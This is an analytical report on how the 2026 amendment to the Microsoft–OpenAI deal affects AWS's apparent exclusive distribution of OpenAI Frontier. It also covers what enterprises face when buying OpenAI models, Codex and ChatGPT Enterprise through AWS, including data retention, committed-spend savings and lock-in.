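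The published terms support AWS's right to sell a version of Frontier that Azure hosted. They are much less clear about whether OpenAI models could run on AWS inside an agent service. OpenAI probably had the better argument from the October terms, but the February sentence about stateless calls gave Microsoft a credible reply. To decide, a court would have needed the contract's definition of an API product and the technical design that OpenAI and AWS were planning, neither of which is public. It is also unknown whether Microsoft gave up any claims about the period before the amendment. BTW Media cautions that the short announcement does not prove the companies resolved every private disagreement.

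## What stayed exclusive after the April 2026 amendment

On 27 April 2026 Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights over OpenAI's models and products. AWS's exclusive right to distribute Frontier appears, from the published texts, to have survived. It comes from a different contract, between OpenAI and Amazon, and Microsoft and OpenAI did not mention it when they announced their amendment.

### The terms of the amendment

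The first term of the short text that Microsoft and OpenAI both published says Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner". The companies do not define the phrase, and it doesn't seem to refer to spending. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, reports that OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s models are now available everywhere* puts OpenAI's agreement with Oracle at $300 billion over five years. If both figures are right, Oracle has the larger contract, and "primary" probably describes Microsoft's status more than its share of the work.

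OpenAI's products will also "ship first on Azure", unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Journalists usually replace "and" with "or", as The Next Web does. The difference could matter if OpenAI finishes a product that needs a chip Azure won't have for six months, and Microsoft still wants the product. OpenAI could launch it on AWS at once under the "or" wording, but would have to wait under the "and" wording because Microsoft has not chosen not to support it.

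The companies probably meant "or" rather than "and." Read literally, their text would require OpenAI to ship a product first on Azure even if Microsoft could support it but refused. But "and" also appears on Microsoft's own blog, so it is not a slip on one website, and the contract's wording is unpublished.

The third term lets OpenAI "serve all its products to customers across any cloud provider". This removed the restriction behind the dispute over stateless and stateful access, so AWS could now offer an ordinary API to OpenAI's models. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026) reports that AWS announced the next day that it would do so, and that customers who wanted OpenAI's latest models had gone to Microsoft for the previous three years.

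The amendment gave OpenAI a new freedom to sell its frontier models through other clouds. Foley thinks it mostly gave Microsoft's approval to what was already happening, because OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google. That is true only of the computing capacity OpenAI was buying. Reuters' *OpenAI lists Google as cloud partner amid growing demand for computing capacity* (2025) describes a deal, finalised in May 2025, that made Google one of OpenAI's suppliers.

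Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's intellectual property through 2032, as set in the October 2025 agreement, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can now grant comparable rights to other companies without breaching its agreement with Microsoft, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

Microsoft's licence may also leave a gap in AWS's exclusivity. It covers OpenAI's products as well as its models, so Microsoft might be entitled to use Frontier's technology in its own agent platform, such as Agent 365, though it is unknown whether the licence extends that far. If Microsoft has that right, OpenAI could not have removed it by making a promise to Amazon. Microsoft would not be selling Frontier itself, but some Azure customers might find its platform a close enough substitute.

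### The money and the end of the AGI condition

Before the amendment, Microsoft gave OpenAI a share of the revenue from selling OpenAI's technology to Azure customers, and OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its own sales, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Breaks Free Of Microsoft, Expands AWS Partnership*. The amendment ended Microsoft's payments, but OpenAI's continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap. The companies have not disclosed the amount of the cap, and the 20% figure comes from press reports rather than their announcement.

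Microsoft can therefore earn money when AWS sells Frontier. If an AWS sale brings OpenAI $800,000, Microsoft would receive $160,000, provided its revenue share still covers sales through other clouds, as OpenAI and Microsoft said it did in February.

The cap limits how much Microsoft gains from extra Frontier sales through AWS. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's revenue target for 2026 is $30 billion, and 20% of that is $6 billion. At that rate, OpenAI would reach a hypothetical cap of $20 billion after three years and four months, or sooner if its revenue grew. If OpenAI would reach the cap before the end of 2030 anyway, an extra sale through AWS gets Microsoft its money earlier but does not increase the total.

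The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Foley and The Next Web both take this to mean that the AGI condition, which could have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights early, is gone. The condition might otherwise have mattered within months. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists in September that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. This was not a formal declaration, and by then Microsoft no longer had any exclusive rights.

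### Microsoft's permission and Amazon's

The amendment settled what Microsoft would allow, but Microsoft and OpenAI could not normally cancel a promise OpenAI had made to Amazon without Amazon's agreement.

After 27 April 2026, OpenAI no longer needed Microsoft's permission to let Google sell Frontier and run it on Google's computers, but it still needed Amazon's, because it had promised Amazon exclusive distribution. In March, OpenAI would have had to consider Microsoft as well, since the two companies had just announced that Frontier would stay on Azure. Under the new term, OpenAI "can" serve its products on any cloud but doesn't have to, so it may keep a product off Google Cloud for any reason, including its promise to AWS.

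Some coverage confuses AWS's rights with Microsoft's. The Next Web writes that AWS now has "exclusive or preferred access" to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's model families. For OpenAI's models this is nearly backwards, since Azure gets them first and AWS has no exclusive right to them. The same article's headline says OpenAI's models were available everywhere in April, but Google Cloud then offered only the open-weight ones, which Google Cloud's *OpenAI models* lists as gpt-oss.

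### Whether Azure can be first if AWS is exclusive

"Ship first on Azure" is compatible with AWS's exclusivity if "ship" refers to where a product runs. Frontier can run on Azure, as it did in February, while OpenAI and AWS are the only companies that sell it. Microsoft would then be paid for computing but would have no Frontier customers of its own. If "ship" also covered sales, Microsoft might appear to have a right to Frontier before AWS does.

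OpenAI's commitments to Microsoft and AWS conflict only if "ship" means that Microsoft must be able to sell the product. If the rule is about where the product runs, OpenAI could launch a second version of Frontier on Azure in 2027 and let AWS sell it the same day. If the rule is about sales, OpenAI would have to offer that version to Microsoft first, which would break its promise to AWS.

OpenAI is unlikely to have signed conflicting contracts, and Microsoft had known about the AWS deal for two months. The Microsoft contract may therefore exempt Frontier, or the rule may cover only products launched after the amendment. The published wording, that products "will" ship first on Azure, fits the second possibility fairly well because Frontier had already launched in February.

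OpenAI's later releases suggest that, for models, shipping first includes a right for Microsoft to sell them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, on 3 September, and Microsoft offered it from launch through a limited access programme on Microsoft Foundry, its service for AI models. AWS made the model generally available on 8 September, the launch date given in AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*. Azure's five-day lead applied only to customers in the limited programme, so some Azure customers may have had no head start.

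Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents doesn't fit this pattern. It is an AWS service that AWS previewed one day after the amendment, so it did not ship first on Azure. The simplest explanation is that the companies regard it as an AWS product that runs on OpenAI's models. Microsoft may also have declined to support it, or agreed to an exception. In any case, the rule does not give Microsoft first access to everything OpenAI helps build.

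The amendment also gave OpenAI more choice in where to host Frontier. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* and some other reports had described a split in which Bedrock served Amazon's Frontier customers and Azure served OpenAI's. That split was hard to reconcile with the February joint statement, but the April terms allowed OpenAI to adopt it, provided that Azure came first.

### OpenAI's products on Google Cloud and Oracle

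OpenAI used its new freedom with Oracle before it did so with Google. On 10 June, OpenAI (2026) announced that Oracle's customers would soon be able to spend credits they had already bought from Oracle on OpenAI's models and Codex. Haranas (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy To Drive ‘Scale’* that by 20 November, Oracle customers in the United States could buy the OpenAI API, Codex and ChatGPT Work through Oracle's marketplace. OpenAI described this mainly as a way to pay, and did not say that the models would run on Oracle's computers for these customers.

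Google's offer includes hosting. On 21 October, OpenAI announced that its models and Codex were coming to Model Garden, Google Cloud's catalogue of AI models. *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the first three models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Developers can connect Codex on their own computers to Google's platform, and Google processes the model requests. The spending counts toward customers' spending commitments to Google.

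The Google offer was still small at the end of the year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud’s Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026) reports that Google invited selected customers to use the models for development and internal testing, but not in production. OpenAI planned general availability "in the coming weeks". A month later its head of partnerships, Colleen Kapase, told Haranas that the work with Google was just starting, with a few pilots.

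The table shows what each of the four companies offered by early December 2026. Dates without a year are in 2026.

| Cloud | OpenAI models and applications | OpenAI Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | Models since before 2026; GPT-6 Astra from 3 September, with limited access at first | Hosts it, according to the February joint statement; no announcement that Microsoft sells it |
| AWS | Models and Codex in limited preview from 28 April and generally available from 1 June; GPT-6 Astra from 8 September; ChatGPT Enterprise from 9 November | Exclusive outside distributor under the announcement of 27 February; no announced date of sale |
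| Google Cloud | Open-weight models earlier; three frontier models, with a Codex connection, in private preview from 21 October | No announcement |
| Oracle | Plan for models and Codex announced on 10 June; API, Codex and ChatGPT Work on sale in the US by 20 November | No announcement |

No cloud other than AWS appears to sell Frontier, and there is no public sign that AWS has started selling it either. Kapase's marketplace strategy, as Haranas describes it, covers AWS, Google Cloud and Oracle but does not include Frontier on any of them.

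EconoTimes' headline about "OpenAI Frontier Models" joining Google Cloud refers to GPT models, not the Frontier platform, though the capitalized "Frontier" makes the two easy to confuse.

### Whether the exclusivity is still in force

None of the three companies appears to have publicly confirmed, changed or dropped the Frontier exclusivity since April. The available evidence is indirect.

Amazon's payments for OpenAI shares suggest that the Joint Collaboration Agreement, which probably contains the exclusivity, was still in force in the summer. Amazon's commitment to buy more shares depended on that agreement. Calcbench quotes a report from three days after the amendment in which Amazon still listed the commitment, and Amazon completed the purchase after 30 June. The companies could still have changed a clause about Frontier without ending the agreement.

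OpenAI's own announcements are less helpful. In *OpenAI Brings Frontier Models and Codex to Google Cloud's Model Garden* (2026), a news site's version of the October announcement, OpenAI repeats that Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner. It includes no similar reminder about AWS and Frontier, but it had little reason to, since it was not offering Frontier to Google. In a joint announcement with AWS on 1 December, OpenAI listed its models, Codex, ChatGPT Enterprise and Managed Agents as available to AWS customers, but not Frontier. That announcement would have been a natural place to advertise an exclusive product that was ready to sell.

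Most likely, the exclusivity still exists and AWS is not yet using it. Google's omission of Frontier fits this, although Google might not have wanted to sell a competitor to its own agent tools anyway. Amazon and OpenAI may also have changed the terms privately. In February, Frontier was one of the few OpenAI products AWS could hope to sell. After April, AWS could sell the models themselves, so Amazon might have been willing to trade part of its Frontier right for something else, though there is no evidence that it did.

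OpenAI's planned share listing could settle the question. Its June filing was confidential (Fortune, 2026), but companies that go public in the United States generally have to describe their important contracts and file copies of some. OpenAI could still black out sensitive terms, as Amazon did in the equity letter.

### How much one exclusive product matters

Microsoft's old exclusivity shows that being the only cloud company to sell an OpenAI product can bring in customers even when OpenAI also sells it directly. According to The Next Web, the productivity software company Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, turned to Microsoft for AI services because Azure was the only cloud that offered OpenAI's models. Superhuman could have bought access from OpenAI, but it evidently preferred to buy from a cloud company. Some businesses will probably prefer to buy Frontier that way too, and AWS is the only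 cloud company allowed to sell it.

ABI Research's *AWS Secures a Strategic Advantage Through Its Latest OpenAI Partnership Extension* made the case for the exclusivity in March, noting that the Frontier package includes governance. AWS could not yet sell OpenAI's frontier models by API, so anything it could get from OpenAI was worth more then than it would be later.

A better argument for the exclusivity today comes from Josh Morganthall, who manages the Microsoft technologies practice at the firm Blue Mantis. He told PPC Land that successful companies will treat models as interchangeable and build around a "control plane", a layer that governs access, data and behaviour across all their models. A company that builds its strategy around one model, he said, has to rebuild it every six months. Frontier is meant to be such a layer. If Morganthall is right, AWS's Frontier right is relatively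 more valuable now that every large cloud offers OpenAI's models, because customers keep their control plane when they change models.

The same argument can count against Frontier, because a company that wants to switch freely between models may not want its control plane to come from a company that makes one of them. David Berry, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, told Foley that businesses are generally moving to several models and vendors to reduce the risk of lock-in. Such a business might choose Agent 365, Google's tools or a product from an independent company.

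The wider availability of the models also helps AWS's competitors. In February, Google could not offer its customers OpenAI's frontier models. Once Google's preview becomes a full release, the home insurer from the earlier examples could run a claims agent on GPT-6 Astra, manage it with Google's tools and pay for everything on its Google Cloud bill. That might meet the insurer's needs without Frontier.

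The exclusivity is worth less than it sounds because AWS would make some of the sales without it. Suppose 100 companies want Frontier:

- 50 are happy to buy it from OpenAI.
- 20 want to buy through a cloud company and mainly use AWS, so they would buy it there in any case.
- 10 mainly use Azure or Google Cloud but have an AWS account, and will buy Frontier through AWS because no other cloud company sells it.
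- 20 also prefer Azure or Google Cloud, and either sign a contract with OpenAI after all or give up.

If, hypothetically, AWS makes 30 Frontier sales and would have made 20 with an ordinary right to resell it, the exclusivity accounts for 10. The real value of the exclusivity likewise depends on the third group, customers who insist on buying through a cloud and mainly use one other than AWS, but will still go to AWS for a single product. That group shrinks as Microsoft and Google improve their own agent platforms, which can now use the same OpenAI models.

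Exclusivity loses OpenAI some sales in the last group. If half of those 20 companies give up, OpenAI loses 10 customers it might have kept by letting Microsoft and Google sell Frontier too.

As of December 2026, the case that the exclusivity matters little seems stronger, mainly because AWS does not appear to be selling Frontier. The exclusivity could become much more important if many large companies adopt Frontier and find it hard to leave. AWS would then be the only cloud company able to sell a product that its competitors' customers could not easily replace, and it would matter a great deal how long its right lasts, which has not been disclosed.

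### Competition authorities

Exclusive deals between AI developers and cloud companies drew regulators' attention before Frontier existed. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon invests $50 billion in OpenAI* reports that in early 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, subpoenaed Amazon, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to examine their partnerships, with a particular interest in exclusivity.

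Tom's Hardware predicted that AWS's rights over Frontier would give regulators "a concrete point of focus", although in February it thought a legal challenge would be premature. The FTC had sent its subpoenas two years earlier, so they are not evidence that it objects to this deal. No competition authority appears to have challenged the Frontier exclusivity or commented on it publicly since February.

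Amazon's investment depended on regulatory approvals, and its completion suggests that no authority blocked it. But a review of a share purchase mainly covers ownership and control, so it would not amount to approval of the distribution terms.

A competition authority would probably struggle to object to the exclusivity as things stand. Exclusive distribution tends to harm competition when it keeps rivals from something they need, and Microsoft and Google can offer their customers OpenAI's models alongside their own agent platforms. Those customers can also buy Frontier directly from OpenAI. Amazon's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic are a more obvious concern, because they are two of the main companies whose models it sells.

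## What the arrangement means for enterprise customers

By December 2026, a company could buy OpenAI's models, its coding agent Codex and ChatGPT Enterprise through AWS, but apparently not Frontier. OpenAI sells all of these products itself, and its models cost about the same either way. Buying through AWS makes a company more dependent on AWS, but can still save it a lot of money if it has committed to spend more with AWS than it needs.

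### What OpenAI sells through AWS

| Offer | Status in early December 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT models on Bedrock | In preview from 28 April, generally available from 1 June | Each model runs only in some locations |
| Codex on Bedrock | In preview from 28 April, generally available from 1 June | Depends on where its model runs |
| Cybersecurity models on Bedrock | On offer since 11 August, with newer models from 1 December | Eligible customers only |
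| ChatGPT Enterprise on AWS Marketplace | On sale since 9 November | Only "eligible" spending counts toward an AWS commitment |
| Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents | Public preview | Not generally available |
| OpenAI Frontier | No announced date of sale | No public listing or price |

The June release was fairly limited. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), GPT-5.5 was at first available only from AWS's data centres in Ohio, and GPT-5.4 only from Ohio and Oregon. On 3 June AWS added GPT-5.4 to GovCloud, its separate cloud for US government work. Bedrock's web console did not yet support either model, so developers had to call them through OpenAI's Responses API.

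AWS appears to have closed the console gap by September (AWS, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra accepts up to 1 million tokens of input. A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word, and AI companies charge by the token. Customers can call Astra from their own programs or set ChatGPT Work and Codex to use it on Bedrock.

OpenAI sells its cybersecurity models under the name Daybreak. Amazon (2026) describes two versions. Daybreak Red gives access to a model trained specially for security work, and Daybreak Blue gives access to a general model with safeguards adjusted for defenders. On 1 December OpenAI moved both to GPT-6 models. It also offered $25 million in AWS credits to customers in essential services, enough to give 500 customers $50,000 each. Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models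 on Bedrock* (2026) reports that the credits expire on 31 March 2027.

The ChatGPT Enterprise subscription on AWS Marketplace includes ChatGPT Work, Codex and dots, which OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes as always-on agents. Haranas reports that customers can also get ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Financial Services there.

### Whether AWS sells Frontier

There is no public sign that a company can buy Frontier through AWS. Frontier does not appear to have a public AWS listing or price, or a named customer that bought it there. When OpenAI brought its products to AWS in April, it announced models, Codex and Managed Agents, but did not mention Frontier. OpenAI's access request form covered the same three offers, as does AWS's product page, *OpenAI on Amazon Bedrock*.

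AWS may still have sold Frontier privately. OpenAI was choosing customers for it individually, and AWS Marketplace lets sellers make private offers that other customers can't see.

In June, OpenAI announced that its "frontier models" were available on AWS, meaning its GPT models rather than the Frontier platform. A company that asks AWS for "OpenAI Frontier" should probably specify that it wants the platform, because AWS may otherwise give it a quote for GPT-6 Astra.

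For now, a company that wants Frontier has to ask OpenAI, though AWS customers can get some similar services. Managed Agents runs agents that remember their work, and since 1 December AWS and OpenAI have offered to send engineers from both companies to work in a customer's AWS environment. *AWS·오픈AI, 보안 AI 협력 강화⋯취약점 대응에 최대 2500만달러 지원* (최, 2026) reports that the customer keeps control of its data and systems and can continue running the finished application in its AWS account after the engineers leave. This engineering help resembles what OpenAI gives Frontier customers, but the companies have not presented it as a way to get Frontier.

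### One bill but two sets of terms

When the home insurer from the earlier examples buys GPT-5.5 through AWS, it pays on its AWS bill, but OpenAI is the seller. According to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.5 (Amazon Bedrock Edition)*, the insurer must accept OpenAI's licence agreement, all sales are final, and AWS does not guarantee that OpenAI's product description is accurate. AWS's own service terms also apply, according to its *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*.

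InfoQ writes that organisations already on Bedrock can use OpenAI's models without a new vendor relationship. That is true for billing and much of the security review, but a customer's lawyers would still have to read OpenAI's terms.

The two companies also divide support. OpenAI supports the model, while AWS has engineers on call at all hours for the infrastructure. The insurer should call AWS if its program gets a permission error. If the model keeps forgetting the $500 deductible, that is probably a question for OpenAI. If an agent suddenly becomes slow, either company could be responsible, and AWS does not explain in the listing who takes charge.

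Large companies seem to care most about existing controls. InfoQ quotes an engineering manager who wrote on Hacker News that their company's contracts with customers list the vendors allowed to process data. An insurer with such contracts with 300 corporate clients could have to amend all 300 to add OpenAI as a processor, whereas AWS may already be on the list. The manager is anonymous, but such contracts are common and are a good reason to pay for a model through AWS even without a discount.

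Marek Porycki, a strategic adviser whom InfoQ also quotes, points out a limit of these controls. CloudTrail, AWS's logging service, records a call to a model but not who had the right to make the decision. In the burst pipe claim, the log could show that the claims agent called GPT-5.5 at 10:14 and which identity it used, but the insurer would need its own record that an adjuster had the authority to approve the $3,700.

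### Where the data goes

AWS divides its data centres into geographic groups called Regions. AWS promises in *Get started with OpenAI GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 models, and Codex* that all processing stays in the Region the customer selects. InfoQ explains that Bedrock has three routing options, only one of which keeps processing in a single Region. Another spreads requests across Regions within the United States or the European Union, and the third can send them anywhere in the world. The wider options can handle more requests, so a company with strict rules about where its data is processed has to make sure its developers don't choose one for speed.

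The company also needs the model it wants to be available in a suitable AWS Region. HKU SPACE's *Get started with OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna on Amazon Bedrock*, a copy of an AWS guide, lists GPT-5.6 Sol only in Virginia and Ohio. Going by that list, a German insurer that had to keep claims data in the European Union could not have used Sol, though AWS may have added Regions since.

AWS keeps some of the data that customers send to OpenAI's models. If an automated classifier flags a request as possible abuse, AWS stores the prompt and answer for up to 30 days and checks them automatically, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. It doesn't share them with OpenAI. Eligible customers can ask for zero retention, and the retention rule doesn't apply to OpenAI's open-weight models. Amazon has advertised the GPT-5.6 models as having "zero operator access at the chip", which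 is consistent with storing flagged requests, but a customer could easily take it to mean that AWS keeps nothing.

A company can also tell Bedrock to retain nothing at all. AWS's *Data retention* describes how this works:

- The setting applies to one Region at a time, so the company has to repeat it wherever it uses Bedrock.
- If a model requires some retention, Bedrock blocks the company's requests to that model. OpenAI's main models are probably in this group unless AWS has approved the company for zero retention.
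- Background mode, which lets a request run for a long time without the program waiting for it, is not available.

By default, the Responses API also stores answers so that a program can fetch them later. A developer can turn that storage off, but AWS may still keep data for safety checks. The insurer's privacy officer should therefore review the account's retention setting rather than rely on a developer's setting in one program.

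These terms can change from one model to the next. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that in June, AWS customers who wanted two new Anthropic models had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days and have people review them. With earlier models, the data had stayed within AWS. AWS now carries out any required review itself and shares nothing with the developer. OpenAI has not imposed a similar condition, and Amazon promised in September that customers would not have to share data with OpenAI to use GPT-6 Astra. Still, the insurer should check the terms each time it changes models.

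Bedrock's rules probably don't cover ChatGPT Enterprise, even when a customer buys it on AWS Marketplace. OpenAI describes it as the same product it sells directly, so the customer's data presumably goes to OpenAI under OpenAI's terms.

### Prices and release dates

Buying through AWS usually costs about the same as buying directly from OpenAI. AWS charges OpenAI's rates for the models, although customers may pay extra for other AWS infrastructure they use. Checking a particular price takes some care because AWS's GPT-5.5 listing has 1,440 separate usage charges, with different charges for things like very long prompts.

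Codex is an exception because customers on Bedrock pay by the token, with no fee per user. Whether this is cheaper than paying per seat depends on how much the developers use it. In an invented example, seats at $30 a month would cost a company with 100 developers $3,000 a month. If 80 of them use $10 of tokens a month and the other 20 use $60 each, the company pays $2,000 on Bedrock. If those 20 use $150 each, it pays $3,800. A spending limit makes sense for a company that expects its developers to hand long tasks to Codex.

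Customers who buy directly from OpenAI have received new models earlier than those who buy through AWS. SiliconANGLE's *AWS brings OpenAI’s AI models and Codex programming assistant to its cloud* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 came out the week before the AWS preview of 28 April. The model became generally available on AWS on 1 June, more than five weeks after its release. GPT-6 Astra reached AWS only five days after OpenAI released it.

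The delay will probably stay short, since GPT-5.5 was a special case. OpenAI couldn't offer it freely on AWS until Microsoft agreed to the April amendment. A five-day delay would rarely matter to an insurer, which would want to test a new model for longer than that. OpenAI says customers who buy ChatGPT Enterprise through AWS Marketplace get new features at the same time as everyone else.

### The saving from committed spend

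The largest financial reason to buy through AWS is an existing spending commitment that the company would not otherwise meet. For example, a firm might have promised to spend $10 million a year with AWS, with any shortfall due at year-end, and also want $1.5 million of OpenAI services. The table shows its total spending on AWS and OpenAI, assuming that everything it buys through AWS counts toward the commitment.

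| Other AWS services the firm uses | Total if it buys from OpenAI | Total if it buys through AWS | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million | $11.5 million | $10 million | $1.5 million |
| $9 million | $11.5 million | $10.5 million | $1 million |
| $10 million | $11.5 million | $11.5 million | None |

In the first row, the firm owes AWS $10 million whatever it does. If it goes to OpenAI, it pays $1.5 million on top and gets nothing for the last $2 million of its AWS commitment. If it goes through AWS, the OpenAI services use up $1.5 million of that $2 million. In general,

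saving = the smaller of (*C* − *U*) and *E*,

where *C* is the commitment, *U* is the firm's other AWS use that counts toward it, and *E* is the OpenAI spending that counts. If *U* is already as large as *C*, the saving is zero.

*E* may be smaller than the firm expects. Redress Compliance, which advises companies on technology vendor contracts, says AWS Marketplace purchases can fill roughly 25% of a commitment, though a customer can negotiate 30% or 35%. For this firm, 25% is $2.5 million, so its $1.5 million of OpenAI services would fit. But if $2 million of the $8 million it already uses is other companies' software from the Marketplace, only $500,000 of the OpenAI spending would count. The firm would then pay $8 million for its other services, $1.5 million for OpenAI's and a shortfall of $1.5 million, for a total of $11 million. It would save $500,000 instead of $1.5 million.

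The limit might apply to models on Bedrock as well as to ChatGPT Enterprise. According to Redress Compliance, some Bedrock models appear on the customer's bill as Marketplace purchases. AWS names OpenAI as the seller of GPT-5.5. In its June notice, AWS wrote that use of OpenAI's models counts toward existing commitments but did not mention a limit, so customers may want to ask whether it applies.

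ChatGPT Enterprise may not count toward a customer's AWS spending commitment. According to Redress Compliance, AWS decided in May 2025 that Marketplace software would count only if it ran entirely on AWS. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on several companies' computers. But OpenAI tells customers that "eligible" spending counts, so AWS may have accepted the product or made an exception. A company would be safer getting written confirmation before it signs.

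A large AWS customer should not expect its usual discount on OpenAI's products either. Redress Compliance says that Marketplace purchases count at the vendor's price, without the customer's negotiated discount on AWS's own services. Cloud Commitment Advisory's *Including AWS Marketplace in Your EDP Discount* (2026) treats the inclusion of Marketplace purchases as negotiable. Both firms sell advice to buyers, so they have an interest in making these contracts sound risky. But asking AWS what counts takes little effort, and in the example the answer could be worth $1 million.

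Renewal is riskier. Suppose the firm commits to $9.5 million for the next year, which exactly covers $8 million of other use and $1.5 million for GPT-5.5. If it then moves the same amount of work to GPT-5.6 Terra, which Amazon says costs half as much, its OpenAI spending falls to $750,000, but it owes AWS a $750,000 shortfall and saves nothing. Redress Compliance found that in 21 of 30 commitments it reviewed, the minimum was already higher than a conservative estimate of actual use. Since AI model prices tend to fall quickly, a company should be reluctant to commit to its current level of AI spending for several years.

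### What a company can take with it

A company that buys through AWS may later want to leave for OpenAI itself or for another developer's model, and these moves are quite different. The table's entries on agents and memory are partly inferred because AWS does not appear to have published a procedure for moving agents or memory.

| What the company has built | Buying from OpenAI directly | Staying on Bedrock with another developer's model |
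|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Copy them | Copy them, test them again and rewrite some |
| Programs that call a model | Change a few settings | Change some code |
| Agent definitions, such as instructions and skills | Probably reuse most of them | Adapt them to different agent software |
| Agents' memory and stored conversations | Export and convert them, if possible | Convert them, if the new software can't read them |
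| Permissions and network rules | Rebuild them | Keep most of them |
| Logs | Keep copies of the old ones and set up new logging | Keep them |

Programs are easy to move from Bedrock to OpenAI because they can use the same software on both services. AWS's sample code uses OpenAI's own software kit, with three settings that direct it to Bedrock: a web address, a key and the model name. To switch to OpenAI, a developer changes those settings and tests the program. A program that relies on Bedrock to store its conversations takes more work to move, because OpenAI won't have the earlier ones.

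Agents are harder to move. Managed Agents and OpenAI's own Agents API both use the Codex harness, so an agent's instructions should mostly carry over, but its permissions depend on AWS's identity system and will have to be rebuilt. Suppose the insurer has 30 agents, and an engineer needs three working days to rebuild each one's permissions and retest it. That is 90 working days, or a little over four months for one person. The insurer could afford this work but would not do it for a 5% discount.

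Buying through Bedrock therefore makes a company more dependent on AWS but somewhat less dependent on OpenAI. If Anthropic releases a better model for insurance claims, the insurer can try it without changing its billing, network or permissions. Shub Bhowmick, chief executive of the consultancy Tredence, told Haranas that developers want to combine models and send each request to the right one, and that the big cloud companies will provide the means to do this. Tredence partners with several of these companies, but his point seems right.

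Reliance on one supplier also creates a single point of failure. If AWS suspects that a customer has broken its rules, it emails questions to the address on the customer's account. If the customer doesn't answer, AWS can suspend access to a model or to all of Bedrock. A company with 30 agents on Bedrock should monitor that mailbox.

### Convenience and caution

OpenAI and AWS promote the arrangement mostly as convenient for customers. OpenAI's Denise Dresser said in April that using its models on AWS was now as easy as clicking a button. Matt Garman of AWS said that customers no longer had to choose between AWS and OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE. In OpenAI's June announcement, the drug company Amgen stresses the value of exploring the models within its existing security and governance. All three statements come from people with an interest in the deal or from its publicity. But some AWS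 customers had already gone to the considerable trouble of moving to Azure to get OpenAI's models, according to *AWS to Resell OpenAI Products After Microsoft Loses Exclusive License* (Curry, 2026).

The main reason for caution is that an agent becomes harder to move the longer it runs, whereas a company can try GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock for a month and leave easily. A company that managed all its agents with Frontier would probably find leaving harder still. AWS would also be the only cloud company selling Frontier, so a customer unhappy with AWS's terms could turn only to OpenAI.

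The convenience seems to outweigh the risk for most AWS customers that only want the models. Before adopting agents, a company should find out how to export their memory and test results, and preferably try the export with one agent. Managed Agents is still in preview, so companies need not rush to put important work on it.

### How many companies use OpenAI through AWS

AWS and OpenAI have not published how many customers use OpenAI's products through AWS or how much revenue this brings in, and most of the available figures measure other things.

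On 1 December, OpenAI announced that its models had "grown faster than any other provider" in less than six months on Bedrock. It did not say whether it was counting customers, tokens or revenue, or whether it compared the same months or each provider's first six months. Fast growth is also easier from a low base. If OpenAI had gone from 1,000 customers to 10,000 while Anthropic went from 100,000 to 150,000, OpenAI would have grown by 900% and Anthropic by 50%, but Anthropic would have added more than five times as many customers.

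Anthropic has said that more than 100,000 customers have used its Claude models through Bedrock, according to Curry. That is a useful indication of how large OpenAI's business there could become, although the total may include customers that tried Claude only once. InfoQ's figure of more than 100,000 organisations on Bedrock also counts potential users of OpenAI's models rather than actual ones.

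In August, Jason Adae, who works on OpenAI's AWS partnership in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said that Codex and ChatGPT Work had 10 million weekly users (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI’s New AWS Director On ‘Significant’ Codex, ChatGPT And Bedrock Opportunity*). That number covers all the ways people get these products, not only AWS. OpenAI had put Codex alone at more than 4 million weekly users in April and more than 5 million in June. Demand for its agents was therefore growing, but it is unknown how much of that demand went through AWS.

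Jay Modh, chief executive of the AWS partner Inituitive.AI, told Haranas in September that businesses had so far adopted OpenAI largely through Microsoft's Copilot. This is one person's impression, but it is plausible because AWS had been selling the models for less than four months.

The named customers are also at an early stage. In June, the design software company Autodesk said its teams were "evaluating" the models and Codex. JPMorgan Chase is already using the cybersecurity models on Bedrock to attack its own systems and find weaknesses. None of these companies has published results showing whether buying through AWS made a difference.

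### Advice for three kinds of buyer

A company that runs mainly on AWS should usually get OpenAI's models through Bedrock. It pays about the same, waits a few days longer for some models and avoids much of the work of approving a new supplier. Before it buys ChatGPT Enterprise, it should work out how much of its AWS spending commitment would otherwise go unused, and ask AWS how much of the purchase will count toward it. If it would use the whole commitment anyway, it can choose whichever seller offers better terms. If it wants Frontier, it should apply to OpenAI now, since there is no date for getting it through AWS, and ask both companies whether it could later move the contract to AWS.

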